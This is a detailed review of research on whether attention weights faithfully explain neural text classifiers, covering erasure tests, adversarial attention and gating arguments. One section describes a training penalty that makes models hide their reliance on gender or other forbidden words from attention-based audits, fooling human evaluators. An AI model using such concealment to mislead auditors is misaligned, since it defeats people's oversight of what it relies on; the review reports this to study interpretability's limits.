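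| Amazon | 4.3 | 2.7 | 7.6 | 2.7 | 87.1 |
| Yelp | 7.0 | 1.5 | 8.9 | 1.9 | 87.7 |

When only one of the two erasures changed the label, it was usually the erasure of the top item, about 3 times as often as the other on Amazon and almost 9 times as often on IMDB. But erasing the top sentence left the decision unchanged for 86% to 91% of documents. Serrano and Smith found this startling because most of these documents have no more than about ten sentences.

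### Erasing down a ranking

Erasing the top item alone may not change the decision, so in the multi-weight test, Serrano and Smith erase items from the top of a ranking downwards until it does. A good ranking should need few erasures. Ideally they would compare the number of erasures with the size of the smallest set of items whose erasure changes the decision, but finding that set means trying every subset, and a review of 16 sentences has 65,536 of them. Instead, they run the same procedure with other rankings. If another ranking changes the decision with fewer erasures, the top of the attention ranking contained items that the model did not need for its decision.

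They compared four rankings: attention, random order, gradients, and attention multiplied by gradients. The gradient here is the derivative of the predicted class's probability with respect to each attention weight, whereas Jain and Wallace take it with respect to the words. It measures how strongly a hidden state supports the prediction per unit of attention. In "waste of time", θ·hᵢ is −4.5 for "waste", −1 for "of" and −0.5 for "time". The prediction is negative, so the gradient ranking is "waste", "of", "time". Multiplying by the attention weights gives −2.99, −0.09 and −0.12, which moves "time" back above "of". Each product is the amount that word adds to θ·c.

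For the models with encoders, ranking by attention often changed the decision in fewer erasures than random order, but it often needed far more than ranking by gradients or by the product of attention and gradients. In 10 of these 16 models, gradients needed fewer erasures than attention on more than half of the test documents. In all 16, gradients needed fewer on at least 1.6 times as many documents as attention did. The product was often slightly better than gradients alone.

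In the appendix, however, Serrano and Smith repeated the single-item erasure with the top item of each ranking. In 14 of the 24 models, erasing the top item by gradient changed the decision less often than erasing the top item by attention. The gradient ranking's advantage must therefore come mostly from documents where several items must be erased to change the decision. Erasing the top item by product changed the decision more often than erasing the top item by attention in all 24 models.

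With every ranking, a surprisingly large share of the items had to be removed before the decision changed in many models, especially the flat ones with recurrent encoders. These models attend to hundreds of words, and softmax typically gives a few of them large weights and the rest very small ones. For several combinations of model and ranking, the median document lost all or nearly all of its items before the label changed, even excluding documents whose label never changed after every item was removed. Someone who looked only at the most heavily weighted words on an attention map would miss much of what kept the decision from changing.

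With a convolutional encoder instead of a recurrent one, the flat models changed their decisions after far fewer words were erased, and with no encoder, they changed after fewer still. In the flat model without an encoder, at most 12.4% of Amazon reviews needed more than half of their words erased to change the decision under any of the four rankings, including random order. In the models without encoders, ranking words by attention generally worked about as well as ranking them by gradients or better, although ranking by the product of the two still often beat both. Serrano and Smith conclude that a recurrent encoder spreads the signal from a few informative words across the hidden states of many others. The weight on a hidden state then needn't correspond to the importance of the word at that position.

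In *Improving the Faithfulness of Attention-based Explanations with Task-specific Information for Text Classification*, Chrysostomou and Aletras (2021) ran a similar comparison but deleted words from the text itself. The table shows the average share of words they had to delete before the decision changed, across five datasets and two forms of attention. It leaves out the models they modified to improve the ranking.

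| Encoder | Attention | Gradients | Attention × gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent (LSTM) | 56% | 44% | 44% |
| Convolutional | 45% | 30% | 27% |
| Separate words | 41% | 21% | 17% |

Ranking words by attention again works best when the model keeps words separate, but ranking by gradient or by the product of the two improves even more. Deleting only the top word changed few decisions under any ranking. With the LSTM, it changed 6.2% of decisions when words were ranked by attention, 6.5% by gradient, and 8.3% by the product.

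Averaged over encoders, following the attention ranking meant deleting 28% of the words in an anaemia note and 88% of the words in a tweet. For the anaemia notes, that was about 610 words, compared with 220 for the product. The share is probably higher for the tweets because most of them mention no drug reaction, and deleting words from such a tweet doesn't add one.

Deleting words also produces unnatural text, which can affect the result. *ICE* (2026) compares attention rankings with random ones in language models. On SST, a Qwen model's attention ranking beat random order in 68.4% of comparisons when the test deleted words, but in 59.6% when it replaced them with retrieved text. For a Mistral model on AG News, the same change lowered the rate from 51.7% to 42.7%, which is worse than random.

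### Redundant evidence

Many of these results rest on the assumption that removing an item the model relied on should change its decision. This assumption fails when a document contains the same evidence twice. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, uses a standard example from philosophy in which Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle at the same time, and either rock alone would break it. Removing one rock doesn't change the outcome, so someone who tested one rock at a time would conclude that neither broke the bottle.

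Serrano and Smith raise this possibility themselves. Several sentences in a question about sport may each be enough to classify it. Suppose two sentences about football have attention weights of 0.6 and 0.3, and a neutral sentence has 0.1. Each football sentence has a θ·h of 4, and the neutral one has 0. The total is 3.6, which gives a 97% probability of "sport", and two thirds of that total comes from the top sentence. Erasing that sentence and rescaling the remaining weights to 0.75 and 0.25 lowers the total only to 3, or 95%. Rescaling adds to the effect of the redundancy, because most of the erased sentence's weight passes to the other football sentence. The single-erasure test would therefore show almost no effect, even though the attention weights ranked the sentences sensibly.

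So the finding that erasing the top item leaves 86% to 91% of decisions unchanged is weak evidence against attention, as are the many values of ΔJS near zero. Leave-one-out scores have the same weakness, since each of two redundant words can get a score near zero. Gradients may have it too. Jukić and colleagues found that methods for scoring words agree less on texts that are easy for the model to learn than on ambiguous ones (an average r of 0.24 against 0.36 on SST). They suggest that easy texts contain so much corroborating evidence that small changes hardly affect the prediction, which leaves these methods with little to measure.

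However, redundancy can explain only so much. Mueller notes that when several causes in a neural network have the same effect, their contributions often add up, so each is still measurable. Redundancy also can't explain why the top item changes the decision more often than a random one. That difference is still evidence that attention has some value as a ranking.

The comparison of rankings in the multi-weight test holds up better. The procedure keeps erasing until the duplicates are gone too, and it tests every ranking on the same document and trained model. In the football example, attention would rank both relevant sentences at the top and remove all the evidence in two steps, which no ranking could improve on. If gradients need fewer erasures than attention, then attention has ranked something unnecessary above something the decision depended on.

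Part of the gap comes from how the test defines importance, though. The gradient has a sign, so its ranking puts the items that support the predicted class first and those that oppose it last. Attention weights have no sign, so the attention ranking may start with strong evidence *against* the prediction, and erasing that evidence only makes the prediction firmer. Serrano and Smith recognise that one could instead ask whether the top items are the most influential for any class, which their test doesn't measure. Still, people usually read a heatmap as showing the reasons for the model's decision, and by that standard the missing sign is a defect.

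Repetition in the text also can't explain why the decisions of models with recurrent encoders take so much longer to change, because the texts are equally redundant whichever encoder is used. The extra redundancy must arise inside the model, as copies of the same signal in many hidden states.

*Evaluating the Faithfulness of Importance Measures in NLP* deals with redundancy differently, by retraining Jain and Wallace's recurrent classifiers as words are removed. The procedure masks the top 10% of words in every text, retrains the model, computes a new ranking, masks the next 10%, and so on. In "The movie is great. I really liked it", once "great" is masked, the retrained model has to rely on "liked", so a faithful ranking should now put "liked" near the top. The score is 0% if masking by the ranking hurts performance no more than masking at random, and 100% if performance drops immediately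 to the level with every word masked.

| Dataset | Attention | Gradient | Input × gradient | Integrated Gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 66.5 | 57.4 | 33.7 | 11.4 |
| IMDB | 29.8 | 3.1 | 28.4 | 32.5 |
| SST | 15.7 | 7.6 | 28.0 | 37.8 |
| Anaemia | 7.6 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 4.9 |

Attention is the best of the four rankings on diabetes and close to the best on IMDB. On SST it does only about half as well as input × gradient, and on anaemia no ranking does much better than chance. Because the model changes at every stage, the scores measure how well attention tends to work in this type of classifier. A heatmap from one trained model could be better or worse.

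These scores also bear on the correlations that Jain and Wallace reported. Their gradient score is closest to input × gradient, which does worse than attention on diabetes, about equally well on IMDB and better on SST. Of those three datasets, only SST gives much reason to trust the gradient ranking over the attention ranking where they disagree.

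## Can a very different attention map give the same prediction?

Shuffling an attention map 100 times covers only a tiny fraction of the possible alternatives, so Jain and Wallace also searched for alternatives directly. For each input, they looked for the map that differed most from the original while leaving the prediction almost unchanged. They called this map adversarial attention.

### The search

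The search keeps the hidden states and the output layer of a trained model fixed and treats the weights as free numbers. It looks for k maps at once, α⁽¹⁾ to α⁽ᵏ⁾, that maximise

Σᵢ JSD(α⁽ⁱ⁾, α) + 1/(k(k − 1)) Σᵢ﹤ⱼ JSD(α⁽ⁱ⁾, α⁽ʲ⁾)

on the condition that no map changes the prediction by a TVD of more than ε. The first sum measures how far the new maps are from the original map α, and the second how far they are from one another. For text classification, ε is 0.01. For question answering it is 0.05, because small changes to many possible answers can add up to a large TVD. In practice, the search subtracts a penalty of 500 times the average amount by which the maps exceed ε. (The paper prints a plus sign before the penalty, which must be a typo, since it would favour maps that change the prediction.) The score for an input is the largest JSD among the maps that met the condition.

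For many inputs, the score came close to the maximum of 0.69, so the two maps hardly overlapped. In the review that contains "what a waste of time", the adversarial map moves the weight from "waste" to other words, mainly "was", and the classifier's output stays at 0.01. Very different maps were only slightly harder to find when the original map gave one word a high weight. Positive diabetes cases were again the exception, because only fairly similar maps preserved those predictions.

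Jain and Wallace argue that "waste" and "was" cannot both be responsible for the score, so a heatmap that highlights "waste" is misleading. They conclude that nobody can say the model made its prediction *because* it attended to particular words. They don't claim that the adversarial map is correct.

### When a different map is possible

With a simple output layer, the attention weights affect the prediction only through one number, the sum of αᵢ(θ·hᵢ) over all the words. A 179-word review has 179 weights, which must add up to 1 and keep that sum the same. This leaves 177 directions in which the weights can change without affecting the output. A text of three or more words therefore always has another map that gives the same prediction, so the search is informative only in showing how far the other maps are from the original.

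In the "waste of time" example from the start, the maps that give nearly the same prediction are all close to the original. The values of θ·hᵢ are −4.5 for "waste", −1 for "of" and −0.5 for "time", and the prediction comes from their attention-weighted sum, −3.2. Only "waste" has a value below −3.2, so it has to keep most of the weight. If the prediction is allowed to change by up to 0.01, the weight on "waste" can fall from 0.67 only to 0.56, and the JSD can't exceed about 0.15. But if the encoder had spread the negative signal so that all three values were −3.2, every map would give the same prediction.

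The film review must be closer to the second case. An adversarial map is allowed to raise the score from 0.01 to 0.02, so all the weight could go to "was" if its hidden state had a θ·h below −3.9. The word "was" is not that negative by itself, but its hidden state can be, because a recurrent encoder passes information from "waste" to its neighbours. This weakens the argument that the two words can't both be responsible, since both hidden states may contain evidence that came from "waste". The search shows that the prediction didn't depend on where the weight went, but "waste" may still have been the word that mattered.

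In transformers, too, different attention weights can give the same output. *On Identifiability in Transformers* (Brunner, Liu and colleagues, 2019) studies attention heads, the separate attention units in each layer. In BERT, a widely used transformer, each head combines vectors with 64 entries. The paper proves that for a text of n tokens (words or pieces of words), one token's attention weights can change in at least n − 65 independent directions without affecting the head's output. For a 128-token text, that is at least 63 directions. The proof guarantees that other attention maps exist, but not that they are very different, because weights can't fall below zero and this limits how far they can change. If one token receives nearly all the weight, the weights may barely be able to change.

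Bhardwaj, Majumder and colleagues (2021), in *More Identifiable yet Equally Performant Transformers for Text Classification*, point out that the head should also be able to compute the alternative map. A head gets its scores by multiplying query vectors with key vectors, and the length of those vectors limits which maps it can produce. They conclude that attention weights are unique more often than the earlier proof suggests, but not always. Naim and Asher (2024), in *On Explaining with Attention Matrices*, try to recover a unique map by removing the part of the weights that has no effect, and they claim to prove that the remaining weights are never negative. The proof is wrong, because if three words have values of 0, 1 and 2 and weights of 0.9, 0.05 and 0.05, the method returns weights of about 0.76, 0.33 and −0.09.

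### Two objections

Wiegreffe and Pinter object to the search, as they do to shuffling, because it detaches the weights from the parameters that compute them. It also finds a separate map for each input, so it never produces a model with adversarial attention across a whole dataset. Jain and Wallace acknowledge that the attention mechanism might be unlikely to produce their adversarial weights.

Whether this objection succeeds depends on the claim being tested. Overriding the weights directly tests the claim that a particular output would have changed had the weights been different, and that claim fails for many inputs. But finding arbitrary weights for one review at a time is not enough to show that a model with this architecture could have learned to attend to entirely different words.

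Their other objection is that attention offers *an* explanation, not *the* explanation, so a second map doesn't make the first one false. A two-class model reduces a whole text to a single number, so it is unsurprising that 179 weights can produce that number in many ways. The objection is persuasive when a text repeats its evidence, because a map could reasonably highlight either copy. Jain and Wallace anticipated this too. They replied that the model should then highlight both copies, but they accept that some people may be content with an explanation that is sufficient but incomplete.

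Wiegreffe and Pinter concede that the reply to the uniqueness argument has a limit. They say uniqueness doesn't matter if an explanation only has to be plausible. But if it has to be faithful, attention analysis has not explained a model that can produce several very different attention maps for the same prediction. They therefore look for such maps in a way that is consistent with how the model works.

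### How much do maps vary anyway?

Training the same classifier with different random seeds can produce different attention maps. Wiegreffe and Pinter measured this variation by training eight models with different seeds. The maps hardly changed on SST, but on negative diabetes cases they varied so much that the very different maps found by the adversarial search look much less remarkable.

The eight models may really rely on different words, so variation between seeds is not itself evidence that the maps are unfaithful. The variation is still a good reason not to treat one model's heatmap of a negative diabetes case as a discovery about the patient's notes, because another run might highlight something else.

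### Training a model to attend elsewhere

Next, Wiegreffe and Pinter trained entire models as adversaries. Each one learns to copy the predictions of a normal base model b while keeping its attention maps away from that model's maps. For each input, the adversary a minimises

TVD(ŷₐ, ŷ_b) − λ KL(αₐ ‖ α_b)

A larger λ puts more emphasis on making attention differ from the base model's and less on matching its predictions. The adversary can't pick arbitrary weights for each text because one set of parameters produces the attention maps for every input. The table gives the model with the highest F1 among those whose average JSD from the base model was above 0.4.

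| Dataset | F1, normal model | F1, adversary | Average TVD | Average JSD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 0.775 | 0.775 | 0.015 | 0.409 |
| Anaemia | 0.938 | 0.942 | 0.017 | 0.481 |
| SST | 0.831 | 0.823 | 0.036 | 0.514 |
| IMDB | 0.902 | 0.906 | 0.014 | 0.405 |

If two maps agree exactly on part of their weight and put the rest on entirely different words, a JSD of 0.405 means that 58% of the weight is in different places. When λ was set to 0, so that the adversary only had to copy predictions, the average JSD on IMDB was 0.043, so copying predictions alone doesn't produce a distance this large.

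Under stronger adversarial settings, the results differ between datasets. On IMDB, another adversary reached a JSD of 0.615 with an F1 of 0.905, so 89% of the attention weight could move without lowering F1. F1 fell to 0.888 only at a JSD of 0.691, where the two attention maps had almost no overlap. On diabetes, F1 had already dropped to 0.690 at a JSD of 0.646, which is worse than with uniform attention.

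Wiegreffe and Pinter accept that most of these results support the claim that attention is easy to manipulate, but they say the single-input search greatly exaggerates how easy it is. For a review that praises "brilliant and moving performances", the search moved all the weight to one arbitrary word, while their trained adversary still gave several words a weight above 0.1. In their plain-language summary, *Explaining machine learning models for natural language* (2020), they write that different maps exist but are not necessarily as common as others had claimed, and that the answer varies with the task and dataset. That is fair for the diabetes results. The IMDB figures seem to me closer to Jain and Wallace's position, because a coherent model with normal accuracy moved nearly all of its attention.

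The imitation test may understate how much attention can vary without changing the prediction. Tutek and Šnajder (2020), in *Staying True to Your Word*, object that an adversary trained to copy the base model's mistakes will tend to learn the same patterns in the data, and therefore similar attention. They add that a high JSD can't show whether the new map is a false explanation or just another reasonable one. They repeated the test on classifiers with an extra training task, predicting masked words from their context, which encourages each hidden state to retain information about its own word. On nearly all the datasets, moving the attention of these classifiers changed the predictions more. This fits the arithmetic above, since a very different map can preserve the prediction only if hidden states at other positions contain the same evidence.

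### Do the maps pick out useful words?

An attention map that isn't unique could still contain useful information about the text. To test this, Wiegreffe and Pinter used their simpler classifier, which processes each word separately. They gave it ready-made attention weights for each text in both training and testing, and compared the F1 scores.

| Source of the weights | Diabetes | Anaemia | SST | IMDB |
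|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simple model itself | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Taken from the normal LSTM | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Taken from an adversarial LSTM | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The normal LSTM's weights gave better results than uniform weights on every dataset, and also better than the weights the simple model learned on its own. The gains on SST are small enough to be noise, but those on diabetes are very large. This is the paper's best evidence that ordinary attention maps are not arbitrary, because a map that highlighted random words could not have helped a model that processes each word separately.

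This result is weaker evidence that the maps explain the LSTM's own predictions. The LSTM reads the whole text before it computes its weights, so it can put less weight on "good" when "not" comes before it. The simple model may benefit from that kind of context. A map can also single out useful words even if the LSTM would have made the same prediction without that map.

The adversary's weights were much worse on SST and IMDB. They scored 0.592 and 0.700, while always answering "positive" would score about 0.67 on both, so the adversarial maps were almost useless as guides to the words. (Anaemia is the exception. The adversary's maps stayed closer to the originals there, and most of the cases are positive.) Wiegreffe and Pinter rightly conclude that adversarial maps are not equally good explanations. But the IMDB adversary in this test, with an F1 of 0.905, classified reviews as well as the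 normal model while its attention maps highlighted words that gave a reader very little information. High accuracy therefore does not guarantee an informative map.

### Hiding the words a model uses

An auditor might look at attention to check whether a model uses information it shouldn't, such as a person's gender. Pruthi, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations*, showed how to defeat such a check. They chose a set of "impermissible" words for each task and added a penalty to the normal training loss:

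R = −λ ln(1 − a)

Here a is the total attention on the impermissible words. With λ = 1, the penalty is 4.6 when those words get 99% of the attention, 0.69 when they get half, and 0.001 when they get 0.1%. These models learn from the correct labels, whereas Wiegreffe and Pinter's adversaries have to copy another model.

In the first task, the models classified people as physicians or surgeons from short biographies. Pruthi and colleagues removed most of the female surgeons and male physicians from the data so that gender would be a useful clue. In the second, the label was the person's gender, which they assigned from the pronouns in the text. In the third, they attached an irrelevant Wikipedia sentence to each SST review, and the models had to avoid attending to the review. In the last, the models predicted from a reference letter whether a student got into graduate school, and the impermissible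 words were the student's rank and percentile. The table shows the LSTM results in per cent, with λ = 1 for the manipulated models.

| Task | Accuracy with the words removed | Accuracy, normal | Attention on the words, normal | Accuracy, manipulated | Attention on the words, manipulated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physician or surgeon | 93.3 | 96.4 | 50.3 | 96.7 | under 0.01 |
| Gender | 63.3 | 100 | 96.8 | 100 | under 0.01 |
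| Sentiment with added sentence | 49.1 | 76.9 | 77.7 | 61.0 | 0.07 |
| Reference letters | 74.7 | 77.5 | 4.9 | 74.2 | under 0.01 |

The gender result is the clearest. An LSTM gets 63.3% right without pronouns, so the manipulated model must be using them to reach 100%, even though it gives them almost no attention. The manipulation did not reduce accuracy on the occupation task either. The LSTM did not really succeed on the reference letters, although Pruthi and colleagues describe the sentiment task as the only outlier. Once its attention to the rank and percentile was gone, it was no more accurate than a model that never saw them. BERT succeeded on both the sentiment and reference letter tasks. On the sentiment task, its accuracy went from 90.8% to 90.2% while the largest share of attention that any head gave to the review fell from 96.2% to under 0.001%.

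They also worked out how the models did it. When they set the attention on pronouns to exactly zero in the manipulated LSTM, it still classified over 99% of the biographies correctly, so the encoder had moved the pronoun information to neighbouring hidden states. A model without an encoder can't do that, and its accuracy fell to about 50% in the same test. That model had instead learned much longer vectors for the pronouns, and an attention map doesn't show vector length. A word whose weight falls from 0.99 to 0.01 makes the same contribution to the context vector if its vector becomes 99 times as long.

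The method also worked on tasks that produce sequences. Networks that learned to copy a random sequence, reverse it or swap neighbouring items kept accuracies of 92.9% or more with under 0.1% of their attention on the correct source positions. Attention was harder to manipulate in translation from English to German. Reducing attention on the matching source words from 20.6% to 7.0% lowered the BLEU score, which measures overlap with a reference translation, from 24.4 to 23.7. Reducing that attention to 1.1% lowered the score to 20.6.

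To test whether people would be fooled, Pruthi and colleagues showed three graduate students heatmaps from the occupation task. The students looked at 50 biographies for each of three models and judged whether gender had influenced the prediction. They also rated, from 1 to 4, how well the highlighted words captured what drove the model's prediction.

| Model | Predictions judged to depend on gender | Rating of the heatmaps |
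|---|---|---|
| Normal | 66% | 3.00 |
| Trained with Wiegreffe and Pinter's method | 0% | 1.00 |
| Trained with the penalty on gender words | 0% | 2.67 |

All three models were about 96% accurate and relied on gender. Wiegreffe and Pinter's method tended to put all the weight on one uninformative word, and the students didn't find those heatmaps credible. The penalty still allowed weight on reasonable words such as "medicine", so its heatmaps were unfaithful but fairly convincing. Three students are too few for the exact ratings to mean much, but they agreed almost perfectly, and probably no one could have spotted the bias in heatmaps that gave gender words no weight.

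This is a serious problem for audits, because a company could submit a model whose attention looks harmless. But it doesn't show that attention misleads when nobody has tampered with it. In the occupation and gender tasks, the researchers knew that gender words mattered, and the normal LSTM gave them much of its attention. These words made up 6.5% of the text in the occupation task and 7.6% in the gender task, but received 50.3% and 96.8% of the attention.

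### Hidden states, words and other tasks

Wen, Subbalakshmi and Yang (2022), in *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective*, asked whether attention picks out the most informative hidden states, regardless of which words they belong to. They collected the hidden state with the most attention from every text in a dataset, then the one with the second most, and so on. For each rank, they estimated the mutual information (how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another) between the hidden states and the model's output. Then they compared the order of these estimates with the order of the attention weights, using a version of Kendall's τ that counts disagreements near the top more heavily.

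For LSTMs with additive attention, the average τ was 0.92. Part of this agreement is built in, because the model computes its output from a sum that gives the most weight to the states with the most attention. But for scaled dot-product attention, the average τ across encoders was only 0.45.

Wen and colleagues also trained adversaries with Wiegreffe and Pinter's method on seven classification datasets. On AG News, the adversary's maps had an average JSD of 0.664 from the originals, and its accuracy was 96%. Yet τ fell by no more than 0.09 on any dataset, so the adversaries still gave the most attention to hidden states that were informative about the output. In the guided model, by contrast, adversarial weights were poor guides on SST and IMDB. The results can differ because the guided model had only the words at the highlighted positions, whereas the adversary had hidden states that could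 contain evidence from anywhere in the text. Attention can therefore be a good guide to a model's hidden states but a bad guide to its input. Wen and colleagues list the missing link between hidden states and input as the main limitation of their work, and people need that link to interpret a heatmap over words.

When Wen and colleagues tried the same training method on question answering and natural language inference, it failed to produce maps that differed from the originals. They report this in one sentence, without figures, so it is only weak evidence that attention is harder to move in these tasks. Jain and Wallace did find adversarial maps for single examples in both tasks. In one question-answering example, John and Sandra each travel to the garden, and the question is where Sandra is. Wiegreffe and Pinter note that the adversarial maps in the question-answering examples moved to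 another occurrence of the correct answer. A search on a single example can exploit such a coincidence, but a trained model needs a rule that works for thousands of questions. Such rules may still exist. Pruthi and colleagues' sequence models also used a new query at every step, and some learned to attend one or two positions away from the correct one.

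## Why can a text classifier do without learned attention?

Vashishth and colleagues argue that attention over a single text is only a gate, a component that multiplies each part of a signal by a number between 0 and 1 to let some parts through and hold others back. Their proof starts from the additive formula for attention scores. In a single-sequence task, the query q is the same for every text, so W₂q is a constant vector b, and a position's score depends only on its own hidden state:

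eᵢ = vᵀ tanh(W₁hᵢ + b)

An earlier language model had gated layers of the form

output = f(X) ⊙ σ(g(X))

where X holds the input vectors and ⊙ multiplies entry by entry. To turn this into attention, Vashishth and colleagues take X to be the hidden states, let f leave them unchanged, let g compute the attention scores, and replace σ with softmax. The sum of the gated hidden states is then the context vector.

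They say the reduction fails for pair-sequence tasks and translation, where the scores also depend on a second text or on the decoder's state. They conclude that the weights in single-sequence tasks are not really attention and do not reflect the reasoning behind a prediction.

### Does the gate argument work?

Replacing σ with softmax is a substantial change because the weights must then sum to 1, so raising one position's score lowers the weights on the others. An ordinary gate depends only on its own position's score. The scores in the "waste of time" example were 2, 0 and 1, which σ would turn into gates of 0.88, 0.50 and 0.73. If the score of "time" rose to 3, its gate would rise to 0.95 and the other two would stay the same. With softmax, the same change would cut the weight on "waste" from 0.67 to 0.26.

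Softmax also can't reduce every word's weight at once, because the weights must sum to 1. In *Understanding Attention for Text Classification*, Sun and Lu (2020) found a three-word text, "is this progress", in which every word had a negative attention score. "Progress" had the highest score and so got the most attention, although it had no clear link to either label. Sigmoid gates would have given all three words weights below 0.5.

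Even if attention counts as a gate, its weights can still be informative, because a weight near zero means that the hidden state contributed almost nothing to the context vector. The proposition applies equally to every single-sequence classifier, so it can't explain why shuffling the weights changes positive diabetes predictions a lot and most film-review predictions very little. Attention also still works as a gate when there is a second text, since the model multiplies each hidden state by one number for any given question.

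Vashishth and colleagues' own annotators found the weights fairly informative. They looked at IMDB attention maps, half of them shuffled, and judged the three most heavily weighted words relevant to the prediction in 84% of the original maps and 12% of the shuffled ones. The classifier was right 91% of the time with the original weights and 84% of the time with the shuffled ones, so the weights picked out relevant words that most predictions didn't depend on. In one review, which praised a film but regretted that it wasn't on home video, the top three words were "great", "too" and "bad". Vashishth and colleagues take this mixture of positive and negative words as a sign of gating.

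The proposition does get one important thing right. If a word's score depends on nothing outside the text, the rest of the network can take over the job of weighting it. In the simplest version of Sun and Lu's classifier, each word has one learned vector, there is no encoder, and the label depends only on whether θ·c is positive or negative:

θ·c = Σᵢ exp(eᵢ)(θ·hᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(eⱼ)

The denominator is always positive, so it can't affect the label. If we permanently multiply each word's vector by its exp(eᵢ) and switch to uniform attention, the numerator stays the same and the denominator becomes the number of words, so the new model gives every text the same label as the old one. Only the confidence changes. For "waste of time", θ·c goes from −3.2 to −11.9. This argument is an original derivation, not a published result.

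This doesn't work when the query is part of the input, because the right factor for a word then depends on the query.

Training may also fail to find the rescaled vectors. In a diabetes note of 1,858 words, a word that would get half the attention needs a vector about 930 times as long to make the same contribution under uniform attention. That may be why performance drops most on the hospital tasks when models train without learned attention. By contrast, in the mathematical model of Barnfield and colleagues, attention starts focusing on the positions that contain the signal after only two gradient steps.

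### How far can new weights move a prediction?

Rescaling explains how a retrained model can manage without learned attention. It doesn't explain why a finished model often gives nearly the same output when someone changes its weights. As in the adversarial search, the weights matter only through the weighted average of the values θ·hᵢ. Sun and Lu call sᵢ = θ·hᵢ the polarity score of a position, and its sign shows which class the hidden state supports. The average is the logit z, the number that σ converts into a probability:

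z = Σᵢ αᵢsᵢ

This gives a simple limit on how far the logit can move when the weights change from α to α′. The bound is again an original derivation:

|z′ − z| = |Σᵢ (α′ᵢ − αᵢ)sᵢ|

≤ TVD(α, α′) × (max s − min s)

Here the TVD between two attention maps is the share of the weight that moved. Both maps sum to 1, so the total weight gained at some positions equals the total lost at others. The logit changes most if all of that weight moves between the lowest-scoring and highest-scoring positions, in either direction. The slope of σ is at most ¼, so the probability can change by at most a quarter of the bound on the logit's change.

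If every polarity score in a text lies between 1.8 and 2.2, the logit does too, because it is a weighted average of those scores. The probability of the positive class then stays between 0.858 and 0.900 whatever the attention weights are, even if all the weight is on a comma.

Now take a four-word text with scores of 6, 0, 0 and 0, where only the first hidden state contains any evidence.

| Attention | Weights | Share of weight moved | Logit | Probability of positive |
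|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned | 0.85, 0.05, 0.05, 0.05 | 0 | 5.1 | 0.994 |
| Uniform | 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | 0.60 | 1.5 | 0.818 |
| Large weight on another word | 0.05, 0.85, 0.05, 0.05 | 0.80 | 0.3 | 0.574 |

Both changes move the logit by the most the bound allows, 3.6 and 4.8. Positive diabetes cases probably resemble this text, and many film reviews probably resemble the previous one. The classifiers for both tasks use the same kind of attention layer but differ in how unequal their polarity scores are.

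The bound holds only if the output layer is linear. With more than two classes, it applies to the difference between any two classes' logits. If a non-linear layer follows the context vector, a small change in that vector can have a larger effect on the output.

### How a recurrent encoder evens out the scores

Without an encoder, a word has the same polarity score wherever it appears. Training can't make "the" strongly positive, because "the" is as common in bad reviews as in good ones and the updates to its score cancel out. With a recurrent encoder, the hidden state at "the" can differ between a good review and a bad one. The derivative of the logit with respect to hᵢ is αᵢθ, so training pushes every hidden state that gets attention towards the correct label. The encoder can move the hidden state at any position this way by passing along evidence from other words, so the gap between the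 highest and lowest polarity scores may shrink.

Mohankumar and colleagues measured the similarity of a text's hidden states by their conicity, the average cosine between each state and their mean, which equals 1 if all the vectors point the same way. For LSTMs, it was 0.69 on IMDB and 0.77 on 20 Newsgroups, compared with 0.08 and 0.13 for vectors in random directions. They argue that similar hidden states produce similar context vectors whatever the attention weights are. They also found that 28.6% of the LSTMs' attention on Yelp went to punctuation, which makes up only 11.0% of the text. The hidden state at a full stop can summarise the sentence before it, even though the full stop itself carries no information about the restaurant.

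But high conicity alone doesn't guarantee a stable prediction, because stability depends on how much the hidden states differ in the direction that the output layer uses. For example, the hidden states (10, 1) and (10, −1) have a conicity of 0.995. If θ is (0, 3), their polarity scores are 3 and −3, and moving all the attention from one to the other changes the probability from 95% to 5%. The diabetes LSTM had a conicity of 0.61, not far below the IMDB figure, yet its positive predictions were sensitive to shuffling.

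In *Is Sparse Attention more Interpretable?*, Meister, Lazov and colleagues (2021) measured how much hidden states mix information from different words. They used gradients to measure each word's influence on each hidden state, then scored how evenly that influence was spread, from 0 (a single word) to 1 (all words equally). Recurrent classifiers averaged 0.71 on IMDB and 0.93 on SST. For texts of average length, these scores are equivalent to equal influence from about 40 of 179 words on IMDB and 15 of 19 on SST. Replacing softmax with a function that can set attention weights to exactly zero hardly changed the scores (0.72 and 0.91). Attention also correlated better with the importance of the hidden states than with the importance of the words.

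Some of Sun and Lu's results show how much information a single hidden state can contain, although they ran the experiment for another reason. They divided the attention scores by a constant λ before applying softmax. A very small λ exaggerates the differences between scores, so one position typically gets nearly all the weight, while a very large λ makes attention almost uniform. The table gives test accuracy in per cent.

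| Encoder | SST, λ = 0.001 | SST, λ = 10 | SST, λ = 10,000 | IMDB, λ = 0.001 | IMDB, λ = 10 | IMDB, λ = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.3 | 82.2 | 79.6 | 55.5 | 89.2 | 89.3 |
| Separate words | 67.9 | 80.8 | 79.3 | 73.3 | 89.6 | 88.9 |
| LSTM | 79.8 | 81.7 | 81.4 | 87.7 | 87.8 | 88.4 |

With λ at 0.001, the classifier without an encoder is only slightly better than guessing, because one word rarely determines the sentiment of a review. The LSTM's performance barely drops, which suggests that one of its hidden states is usually enough to classify a review. A softmax this steep is also hard to train, which may explain part of the drop in the other two rows.

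The columns for λ = 10,000 show that mixing is only part of the explanation. On IMDB, even the classifier without an encoder does as well with nearly uniform attention as with λ at 10. Sun and Lu found that words linked to a label developed large polarity scores when λ was large, and they attribute the sustained accuracy to these scores, an effect close to the rescaling described above. So a sentiment classifier that keeps words separate can learn to do without attention, but if it has learned to rely on unequal weights, its encoder does nothing to offset a change in them.

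Keeping words separate lowers performance. Mohankumar and colleagues' version of such a classifier scored 88.3% on IMDB, against 89.5% for the LSTM. The gap was larger on diabetes, where it scored 85.4% against the LSTM's 92.3%.

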